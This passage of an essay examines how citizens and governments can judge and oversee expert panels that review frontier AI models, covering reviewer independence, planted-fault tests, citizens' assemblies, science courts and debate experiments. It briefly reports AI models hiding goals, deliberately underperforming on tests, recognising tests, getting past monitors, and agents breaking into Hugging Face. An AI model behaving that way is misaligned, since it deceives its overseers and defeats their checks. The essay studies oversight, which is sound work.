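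An eighth reviewer from the same background would raise the figure from 1.75 to only 1.78. A reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the others' could raise it to 2.75 if the panel gave her estimate the right weight, a larger increase than a thousand more reviewers from the same background would produce.

Nobody has measured r for AI reviewers, and Levy argues that novices cannot judge it. Scientists have to rely on one another, and telling healthy reliance from herd behaviour takes detailed knowledge of the field. People who reject climate science accuse climatologists of "groupthink" because the charge is easy to make and hard for an outsider to assess.

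I think Levy is right about the exact degree of dependence, but some of its causes are easy to see. A citizen can ask whether the seven panel members trained in the same laboratory, used the same data from the company or read one another's drafts before forming a view. The panel could have each member write an estimate before the first discussion and publish all seven afterwards. If the estimates started far apart and ended up identical, readers would want to know why.

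Anderson asks citizens to look for agreement across a whole field. On climate change, she cites a 2004 survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. There is no comparable body of work on a new AI model, because few people outside the company have examined it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. Citizens can do that, but their government still has to decide whether to allow the model's release.

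### What a verdict is worth

Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 100 are dangerous. Before any review, a citizen who knew this would give each model a 10% chance of being dangerous.

In this example, an honest panel reviews 900 safe models and 100 dangerous ones. It calls 95% of the safe models safe, and also 30% of the dangerous ones, so it clears 855 safe models and 30 dangerous ones. About 3.4% of the cleared models are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models reviewed. Although the panel makes plenty of mistakes, a model it clears is about two-thirds less likely to be dangerous than a model it hasn't reviewed.

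A captured panel is just as accurate on safe models but also clears 90% of the dangerous ones. It clears 855 safe models and 90 dangerous ones, so 9.5% of the models it clears are dangerous. Its reports might look equally thorough, but a citizen would learn almost nothing from its verdict of "safe".

| | Honest panel | Captured panel |
|---|---|---|
| Models it clears, out of 1,000 | 885 | 945 |
| Dangerous models among those it clears | 3.4% | 9.5% |
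| Models it refuses, out of 1,000 | 115 | 55 |
| Dangerous models among those it refuses | 61% | 18% |

All these rates are invented. The calculation also assumes that every model is either safe or dangerous, that the panel is equally accurate on all of them, and that it answers only yes or no.

The public therefore needs to know how often a panel refuses and how often its verdicts turn out wrong. The refusal rate alone isn't enough, since a panel that refused 115 models at random would leave the danger at 10%. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, since the honest panel is right about 92.5% of the models, and a panel that called everything safe without looking would be right about 90%. Goldman points out that a mechanic who finds the correct repair among countless possibilities probably isn't guessing. A correct verdict of "safe" is weaker evidence of skill, because there are only two possible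 answers and "safe" is usually the right one.

An unbroken record of approvals can even count slightly against a panel. The honest panel would clear ten models in a row about 29% of the time, and the captured one about 57%. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of panel equally likely should conclude after ten straight approvals that hers is about twice as likely to be captured as honest.

In 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion three times, once about sabotage by Opus 4.6 and twice about automated research, the second time in its review of the August report. Three agreements are weak evidence about whether a reviewer is captured, since the honest panel would clear three models in a row 69% of the time. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence are more informative than its verdicts, because a captured reviewer would have little reason to write them.

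A second opinion helps if it is at least partly independent. Suppose another team reviews every model the honest panel cleared, agrees with 95% of the correct clearances and catches half of the mistakes. The share of dangerous models falls from 3.4% of those the panel cleared to 1.8% of those both cleared.

Even if the panel judges the risk accurately, citizens still have to decide whether to follow its advice. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* distinguishes trusting experts enough to believe them from trusting them enough to do what they recommend, and argues that the second kind of trust raises special difficulties for novices. If the seven panel members recommend release, a citizen has to consider both whether they know their subject and whether they share her attitude to danger.

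### Why track records are thin

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people can't check her calculation now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can see whether the eclipse happens. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that astronomers know something. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for other experts.

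Reviewers of frontier AI get few chances to prove their judgment, because the disasters people fear most are rare. A long run without one is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are good.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If the seven find a weakness and the company repairs it, no attack follows, and critics can say there was never any danger. Companies and governments spent heavily to repair old software before the year 2000. Few important systems failed, and people still argue about how many of the repairs were necessary.

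Refusals can't be checked against outcomes, because when a review panel keeps a model off the market, nobody finds out what the model would have done there. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they turn down, since they never find out who would have repaid.

A panel's good record with old models also may not carry over to new ones. By the time outsiders know how a model has behaved over two years, its developer will have stopped selling it, and the panel will be testing successors that may be better at recognising tests.

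Some philosophers would distrust experts here even without these problems. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. Philip Tetlock's long study of 284 political experts, published in 2005, found that simple statistical rules predicted events better than the experts did, which gives this some support. But it would be odd to conclude that mechanics and weather forecasters know no more than the rest of us. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggested in 2009 that intuitive expertise develops where events follow regular patterns and people quickly learn whether they were right. Experts find out within minutes whether an attack on a safeguard worked, but may never find out whether they were right about a model having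 hidden goals.

### Retests, forecasts and planted faults

Governments could create some of the missing record. Sports authorities may keep athletes' samples for up to ten years and test them again when methods improve. Retests from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than a hundred athletes who had originally passed. Developers could keep every model that a panel had cleared, so that a different team could examine it a few years later. The second review would come too late to stop a disaster, but it would show how often the first panel had missed something.

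Forecasts would give quicker results. The seven could state the probability that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within 90 days, or that a second team will find a serious flaw. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. After a few dozen forecasts, a citizen could compare the panel's average score with that of someone who always predicted the usual rate.

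Scoring reviewers' forecasts works for common events, but not for catastrophes. If the true chance is one in a thousand, a reviewer who says one in a hundred is wrong by a factor of ten, yet her average score is only 0.00008 worse, a difference that would take an enormous number of forecasts to detect.

Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to rare ones. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, was about 2%. A non-expert can't tell from those records which group is right about 2100.

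Testing experts with planted faults comes closer to measuring what the public wants to know. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners the image of a weapon that isn't in the bag and record whether they notice it. In a similar test in 2015, American undercover agents reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

AI researchers have begun to do the same. In 2025 a group led by Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only a customer's level of access, failed. Later that year, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones.

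A regulator could give the seven a mixture of clean and doctored models and publish how many of the doctored ones they missed. This would estimate their miss rate, which is what distinguishes the honest panel from the captured one. If the seven missed three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate would run from about 7% to 65%. If they missed 30 out of 100, it would run from about 21% to 40%. Ten doctored models could therefore be enough to identify a terrible panel, but too few to estimate a decent panel's miss rate precisely.

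The method has weaknesses that a larger sample won't fix. Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own during training. A captured panel might also do well on the regulator's test but still go easy on a real client. The test measures skill, so the public would need other evidence about honesty.

### Fields where only experts recognise experts

The problem gets worse if it takes an expert to recognise an expert. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it isn't connected to another field where they do. Anyone can test an axe thrower by watching her throw at a target. Outsiders have no such test for particle physicists, but particle physics isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen thinks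 morality and art may be islands. He calls a field that is merely very hard for outsiders to check a "cognitive swamp", and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

Non-experts can usually tell whether an expert has broken a model's safeguards, because they can see whether the model gave the forbidden answer, but they cannot easily check whether an expert is right about whether a model has hidden goals.

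When people have to use their own judgement of a subject to choose their experts, those with poor judgement will choose badly, and the experts will confirm their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber". It doesn't require laziness or bad faith. A minister who sincerely believes that fears about AI are exaggerated will find reviewers who agree with him more sensible than the others. He appoints them, and their reports make him more confident. A minister with the opposite belief would grow just as confident in the same way.

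Nguyen also thinks that an island can have no "public license", meaning a way of identifying experts that people on different sides would all accept. This is a serious problem for a review panel, whose job is to give a divided public a verdict that all sides can accept.

Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even in a field where only experts can recognise other experts. He rejects the view that such advice is useless because only people who don't need it can tell whether it is good. Most people aren't complete novices, and someone with partial knowledge can recognise a person who knows more, for example because that person keeps raising objections that turn out to be right. A computer-security official who has never trained a large model could judge AI reviewers this way, and citizens with reason to trust the official could rely on her opinion.

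Another reply is that success in the testable part of a field is evidence of skill in the rest. Nguyen allows this inference in morality, where a friend who judges well on matters we understand may deserve our trust on matters we don't. But he points out that it works only if the parts of the field are connected. Finding a way past a filter and detecting a hidden goal may be different skills. Planted faults can test the second skill directly, which makes it easier for non-experts to judge reviewers in that part of AI review, at least for the kinds of hidden goals that researchers know how to plant.

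Levy would stop trying to make novices into good judges of experts. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and that the criteria are sensible, but he thinks people use them to extend trust they already have, so those who start by trusting the wrong sources get little help. He would rather promote better trust from the start. That may be good advice for a society, but somebody still has to choose the seven reviewers, and the losing side will want a reason to accept them.

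### How well laypeople choose

I know of no experiment that has tested how well laypeople choose between experts who review AI. Research on other subjects suggests that they can recognise reliability under some conditions but do badly when they already care about the answer.

Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,500 American adults descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials, such as professorships at major universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each participant then read a passage in which the scientist called something, such as climate change, either a serious risk or an uncertain one. The scientist's credentials were the same whichever position he took. Participants judged whether he was a trustworthy expert. When he described climate change as an established danger, people with strongly individualistic values were over 70 percentage points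 less likely than those with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one.

This tendency is close to Nguyen's echo chamber, although climate science isn't what he calls a cognitive island. Anderson calls it "cultural cognition" and blames it, along with irresponsible media and social circles divided by party, for the gap between climate scientists and the American public. She thinks citizens can apply her criteria but often aren't inclined to.

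Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found more encouraging results in 2019, when they asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This was partly because people distrusted sources they had never heard of. That habit is useful with fake news sites, but it would also lead people to distrust competent AI evaluators they don't know.

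Laypeople can also learn something from the work itself if an expert summarises it well. In a 2020 study by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology read short descriptions of 27 social science findings and predicted whether other researchers had repeated them successfully. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the descriptions also stated how strong the original statistical evidence was. A panel might help readers in the same way by marking the claims that have weak evidence.

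Kahan's participants knew the scientist's conclusion before they judged his expertise. A legislature can avoid that by setting its standards for reviewers in advance, including how many planted faults a panel has to find and which financial ties disqualify a member. People who disagree about AI will find it easier to agree on these rules before they know which side the first verdict will support.

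## Citizens' panels and public hearings of experts

Most citizens have no time to learn how reviewers test an AI model, but a few dozen could learn a good deal if a government paid them to spend several weeks questioning experts. The rest of the public could then hear from people with no stake in the industry as well as from the seven reviewers. The best precedent comes from biology and is fifty years old.

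### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and cause a new disease. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for this "recombinant DNA" research at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings, where scientists contradicted one another before overflowing audiences. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended the moratorium. It also voted to create a board to examine the research.

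The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. His letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), explains why he rejected two other designs. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutrals. A board of scientists would have been hard to fill with people who hadn't taken a side, because the dispute was among scientists.

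Sullivan appointed nine residents. The chair, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest. The other eight were a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, an academic who studied urban development, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The nurse and the doctor knew something about disease, but nobody on the board had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026).

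The board had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, see laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. For about four months the members met twice a week, partly in public. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The witnesses ranged from laboratory technicians to officials of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that had just issued safety guidelines for the research.

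The eight panel members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. They wanted laboratories to train all their staff, use specially weakened bacteria for P3 experiments, test altered organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and check whether any had survived in workers' intestines.

On February 7, 1977, the council voted nine to none to put these conditions into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 for each day of violation, let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules, and created a permanent committee to oversee the work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

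### What the eight residents could judge

The board's members could not work out for themselves how likely an altered bacterium was to survive outside a laboratory, but they could notice when a confident claim had little evidence behind it. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) includes comments by Sheldon Krimsky, the academic on the board, who wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogies or on large conclusions drawn from little data. Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory, so the board required laboratories to look for failures.

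A lay panel on AI could do something similar. If a developer claims that its monitors would catch sabotage, the panel can ask what the claim is based on and recommend that the company keep testing it after release.

The verdict didn't end the dispute. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that when the board presented it to the council, the Harvard biologist George Wald was explaining why he opposed the research. Mayor Vellucci wanted to extend the ban on experiments by 90 days, but the council agreed on 30.

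It is hard to tell whether the board was right. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has come from the research since, but the NIH's weaker rules might also have prevented one. The geneticist George Church, who worked in the field at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Sullivan's instructions to the board dealt with containment and accidents, so the board would have had to go beyond its instructions to address misuse.

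Park and Thacher give some of the credit to scientists and technicians who were willing to challenge Harvard and MIT. They also warn that other cities can't count on having an official who chooses board members so well. An AI board would struggle to find such witnesses, because outside critics haven't seen the evidence and employees may risk their jobs by discussing it. Cambridge also kept the experiments on hold while its board worked. Without a similar pause, a board that took four months to review an AI model would probably finish after the model's release.

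One advantage of a local board was that the council could call on it again. The council reactivated the board in 1980, when companies wanted to use the technique for manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The lottery replaces the judgement of someone like Sullivan. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met over four days in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland.

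To select the panel, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics. This corrected some of the differences between the volunteers and other people. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents and 38% of the final group. But the lottery could only choose from the volunteers, who were 2.5% of the people contacted and may differ from everyone else in ways the organisers didn't measure.

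On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what resources it needs. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation and data security with the group.

On the second day, members asked Salathé and another speaker questions, then worked in groups to write down what they had learned.

During deliberation, members sorted their concerns into eight clusters and reduced these to five issues. Facilitators ran an exercise to make people aware of who was talking too much.

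On the last day, members drafted, debated and voted on proposals while the organisers edited the text on a screen everyone could see. The 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

The Cambridge board argued in its report that knowledge can't justify exposing the public to a risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". An assembly is a good way to find out what informed citizens would accept. It could recommend how much worse to rate a catastrophe than the loss of a model's benefits, the ratio Ruth and Daniel disagreed on. It could also help write a review panel's terms of reference, including which harms the panel must examine, which mistakes it should try hardest to avoid and which financial ties disqualify a member.

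Citizens can answer these questions after a general explanation of the technology. They can also take their time, since the same answers would apply to many models. But the organisers have to ask specific questions. The Swiss assembly chose its own issues, and its proposals ranged from fighting cybercrime to funding sports clubs, but none set out how much risk a reviewer should accept.

Few people could say straight away whether a catastrophe is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as losing a model's benefits. An assembly might do better with concrete choices, such as whether to delay a useful medical model by a month to halve a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The organisers should ask the same question in several ways, because no one can rely on an answer that changes with the wording.

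A citizens' assembly would be bad at technical diagnosis. If a model has got past its monitors, someone who can read the records has to quickly find out how. An assembly of forty people would need weeks just to learn what the records meant, and showing the records to that many people would make a dangerous leak more likely.

An assembly is also too slow for emergencies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no organiser could have posted 7,000 letters and waited for replies. But an assembly could recommend limits on emergency powers in advance, such as how long officials may suspend a model before they must publish their reasons. Afterwards, another assembly could judge whether the officials had kept to those limits. Its members would need experts to establish what had happened, but they could judge the officials' conduct without a computer science degree.

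### What governments have done with the results

EPFL's report offers the Swiss proposals as "a working basis" for politicians and researchers, and mentions no promise by a government to answer them. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens for a panel on AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. Politicians and researchers elsewhere have asked for their own assemblies. A committee of the Irish parliament called for one in its first interim report, which contained 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar request to the UK government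 for a permanent assembly.

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have varied widely in their effect on policy. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to forward the climate proposals of a 150-citizen assembly "without filter", but he then rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. In both countries, the people who had called the assembly decided how much weight to give its recommendations.

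### Opposing experts in a science court

Citizens' assemblies usually hear experts one after another. By contrast, the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s and 1970s would have had scientists defend rival positions and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientist judges. *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (Pamuk, 2022) notes that the idea was popular and had President Ford's support.

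Kantrowitz's court would have ruled only on facts and left questions of value for a later stage. In 1976 Minnesota tried to use such a court in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) reports that the farmers rejected it as a trick to give power to unelected experts. Their objection had some merit, because a ruling on the line's dangers would not have settled whether they should have to live beside it.

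Pamuk keeps the rival experts but replaces the scientist judges with a jury of citizens chosen at random. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she explains that the court would debate a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to impose a strict or a looser lockdown. Scientists on each side would question one another about their evidence and uncertainty. The jurors would bring their own political beliefs and recommend one of the two policies, but the government would not have to follow their advice.

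In a hearing on an AI model, one expert could defend the developer's claim that the risk is "very low", while another argued that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Each would have to answer the other in public, and a jury of citizens would then recommend release or delay. The jurors should also be able to propose a third option, such as releasing the model to a few customers first, because it might be better than either.

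Pamuk thinks open disagreement can protect trust in science. She recalls that in early 2020 American health officials unanimously advised against masks, although scientists disagreed in private. When the officials reversed their advice in April, their show of unity made people less willing to believe them. Open debate can also show people what scientists agree on. People who watch scientists argue about vaccine policy, for example, will notice that none of them calls vaccines useless.

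Pamuk agrees that jurors would need to understand more science than many people do now, though they wouldn't need a doctorate. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the problem that many jurors would arrive with opinions, whereas a trial jury is supposed to be unbiased. Pamuk wants jurors to bring their political beliefs because they are choosing a policy. The organisers can still avoid a jury made up mostly of people who already agree with each other.

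Since 2018 Ellad Tadmor has taught a course at the University of Minnesota in which students argue both sides of a question before a jury of local volunteers. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* reports that a juror in a 2019 trial on nuclear power trusted the students because he saw them as impartial. AI experts would know far more than the students, but many of them have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them.

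### Testing whether debate helps non-experts

AI researchers have tested a similar format, mainly to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a question, and a non-expert judge chooses between them. In some experiments, other judges hear only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

In early versions, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate instead, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Other work that year, with AI models as judges, found no consistent benefit when the debaters had no private information.

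Later experiments used scientific questions, which are closer to AI review, and found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges could question the AI debaters. Their accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser.

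*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again.

| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
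|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group, by a vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A single judge who had read a debate did only slightly better than chance, which was 50%. Groups did better when the researchers combined their members' separate answers. Discussing the question after the debate didn't help, as people's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When AI models served as judges and had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy. People may behave differently, but a citizens' jury would be wise to record each member's vote before discussion begins.

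When jurors' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than a single juror only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 25 jurors has a 58% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. But if a clever argument misleads most people, so that each juror has only a 42% chance, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, and a bigger jury would do even worse.

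In all these experiments the researchers knew the correct answers. Nobody knows for certain whether a new AI model has hidden goals, so organisers could not score a jury's verdict on that question. They could first test the jury on models with planted faults, as a regulator might test the seven reviewers. Two experts would argue over whether a model had a hidden goal, and only the regulator would know the answer. If juries did no better than chance, the organisers should give them questions about values and leave the search for hidden goals to specialists.

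### Who briefs the citizens

Whoever explains the subject to a panel's members can influence what they recommend. A professor at the centre that organised the Swiss assembly introduced its members to AI. By the end, members on average saw AI more favourably than before, and they proposed, among other things, lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example.

This doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the members. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. People may also become less afraid of a subject simply because they understand it better. Members rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but beginners can hardly notice what a lecture leaves out.

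A lone adviser can strongly influence people's answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about half of the people who started with the right answer switched when the adviser argued for a wrong one, and about three-quarters of those who started with the wrong answer switched when the adviser was correct. A single honest and competent adviser is therefore useful, but if citizens could reliably recognise one, they would have little need for an assembly.

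A better arrangement is to let critics and defenders of the developer each write part of the briefing and check the other's part for errors. Panel members should also be able to call witnesses whom the organisers didn't choose. The organisers will still influence the outcome by choosing the question, which is a reason for parliament to set it openly.

### Evidence that citizens may not see

A citizens' assembly can't weigh evidence that a company won't show it. This hardly matters for many of the tasks that suit an assembly best, since citizens don't need a model's training records to decide how many deaths would outweigh a cure. Secrecy is a bigger problem if they have to judge a particular model.

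Ordinary people sometimes hear secret evidence. In 2014 and 2015, English jurors heard much of the terrorism case against Erol Incedal behind closed doors and had to keep it confidential. Citizens on an AI jury could accept a similar duty of confidentiality. The rest of the public would have to take their word for what they had seen, as it now takes METR's. It might trust the jurors more readily, since they would have no careers in the industry to protect.

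In the early debate experiments, the judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. A developer could similarly let two opposing experts read a confidential file, and could confirm that the short passages they quoted from it were genuine. If one expert quoted a sentence misleadingly, the other could quote the sentence after it. This works only if the developer gives its critic the same access as its defender.

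### Skilled advocates

Citizens may side with the better speaker. According to Cambridge Day's account of the 1976 board, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but the existing data also supported them. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the polish or the data persuaded the members.

Persuasive skill is less worrying when both sides have it. In Khan's experiments, judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, presumably because the skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. But a developer's expert might have a staff and months to prepare, while the critic has only her spare time. A public body should therefore pay both and give them equal time and equal access to the model.

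### Members nobody elected

Like the seven reviewers, the members of a citizens' assembly are unelected. A lottery gives everyone willing to take part an equal chance to serve, but the public can't vote a bad member out. If the assembly had the final say over an AI model, a citizen could fairly ask what gave its members authority over her.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that panel members learn things other people haven't, and may change their minds as a result. Everyone else would then have to defer to them blindly to follow their decision. The Swiss members began as a rough sample of the region, but their view of AI had changed after four days of lectures and discussion.

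The best reply is that an assembly should advise and leave the decision to an elected legislature. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have suggested that other citizens can treat an assembly as a trusted source of information and still make up their own minds. Oregon has tried this with ballot measures. A panel of about 20 voters questioned both campaigns for several days and wrote a page of findings, which the state sent to every voter. A citizens' jury could publish a similar page beside the seven reviewers' verdict, listing which of their answers it found convincing and which questions they avoided.

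Advice is also easy to ignore. A legislature can make this harder by promising beforehand to debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

### Which decisions people accept

In a 2022 study by Christina Pan and colleagues, American Facebook users considered a panel of experts more legitimate than a jury of users for deciding what people may post. Supporters of citizens' panels often assume instead that the public will accept a decision more readily if people like themselves made it. The researchers told participants that paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had made each decision. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

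In a Norwegian experiment that Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters published in 2018, people were more willing to accept a decision from a group that resembled them, and also from one that knew the subject. This gives some support to having the seven reviewers report on the evidence and a citizens' jury question them. Neither experiment concerned the safety of AI models, and both measured only perceived legitimacy.

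Consulting citizens can also reduce political support. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Belgium to judge different ways of reaching a decision. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, a citizens' panel increased political support when the government adopted its recommendations, but reduced support when the government didn't. A minister who intends to follow the seven reviewers whatever the citizens say would do better not to convene a citizens' panel.

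## Who can question, overrule or dismiss the panel

A citizens' jury can ask the seven reviewers awkward questions, but it can't change their verdict or remove them. Someone needs those powers, because even honest reviewers make mistakes and captured ones have little wish to correct theirs. But whoever holds them will probably know far less about AI than the reviewers do.

### Two chains of accountability

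According to Rost's summary of a 2007 work by the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, a body that holds an agent to account must be able to find out what the agent did, make the agent justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. These conditions aren't all met when a newspaper criticises the seven panel members, since it can neither punish them nor make them reply, or when a minister sacks them without hearing their reasons.

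AI review needs two accountability relationships. The company has to answer to the panel, and the panel has to answer to the public, usually through ministers or a legislature. Which relationship fails varies by reviewer.

| Reviewer | Does the company answer to the reviewer? | Does the reviewer answer to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Only if it chooses to, since the institute can't demand access or block a release | Partly: MPs can question the institute, and ministers can change or close it |
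| Contracted evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic | It gives access and faces public criticism, but needn't change anything | No public body appoints the evaluator or can replace it |
| Industry body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Only as far as its members agree | It answers to the companies that fund it |

British ministers set up their institute in 2023 without legislation. Rost points out that if a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. MPs can therefore question the institute about its tests without ever learning that a company refused one.

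METR can only try to persuade Anthropic to change. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports. The White House accord doesn't supply those tools. It contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

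The members of an industry body can leave it, and Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies would have too much influence over how such a body is run and financed.

The government institute would be the easiest of the three to fix. Parliament could give it a right to demand access and a duty to report refusals. Giving a contracted evaluator the same right would make it more powerful but no more answerable to voters.

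### Rating six arrangements

Rost compared six existing arrangements, five for governing AI and one for nuclear material, on six qualities: accountability, legitimacy (whether decisions have a public justification that people could accept), corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI system), non-domination (whether people affected by a decision can challenge it), subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the lowest level that works) and resilience (whether the arrangement survives stress). He used written criteria to rate each arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on each quality. Accountability fails, for example, if any of Bovens's three conditions is missing.

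| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
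| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

In Rost's comparison, medical device regulation does best on accountability. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, questions manufacturers, and can order a recall. Nuclear inspectors also score well, but Rost includes them mainly to warn about the popular analogy between nuclear inspection and AI testing. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but AI tests can only show that a model has an ability, not prove that it lacks one.

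Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost suggests this is because people can't assess a justification or challenge a decision unless they can follow it, while a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works. If he is right, a minister who can't read a training record can still stop a model. But a minister who overruled a refusal and released a model would be accepting a danger he couldn't assess.

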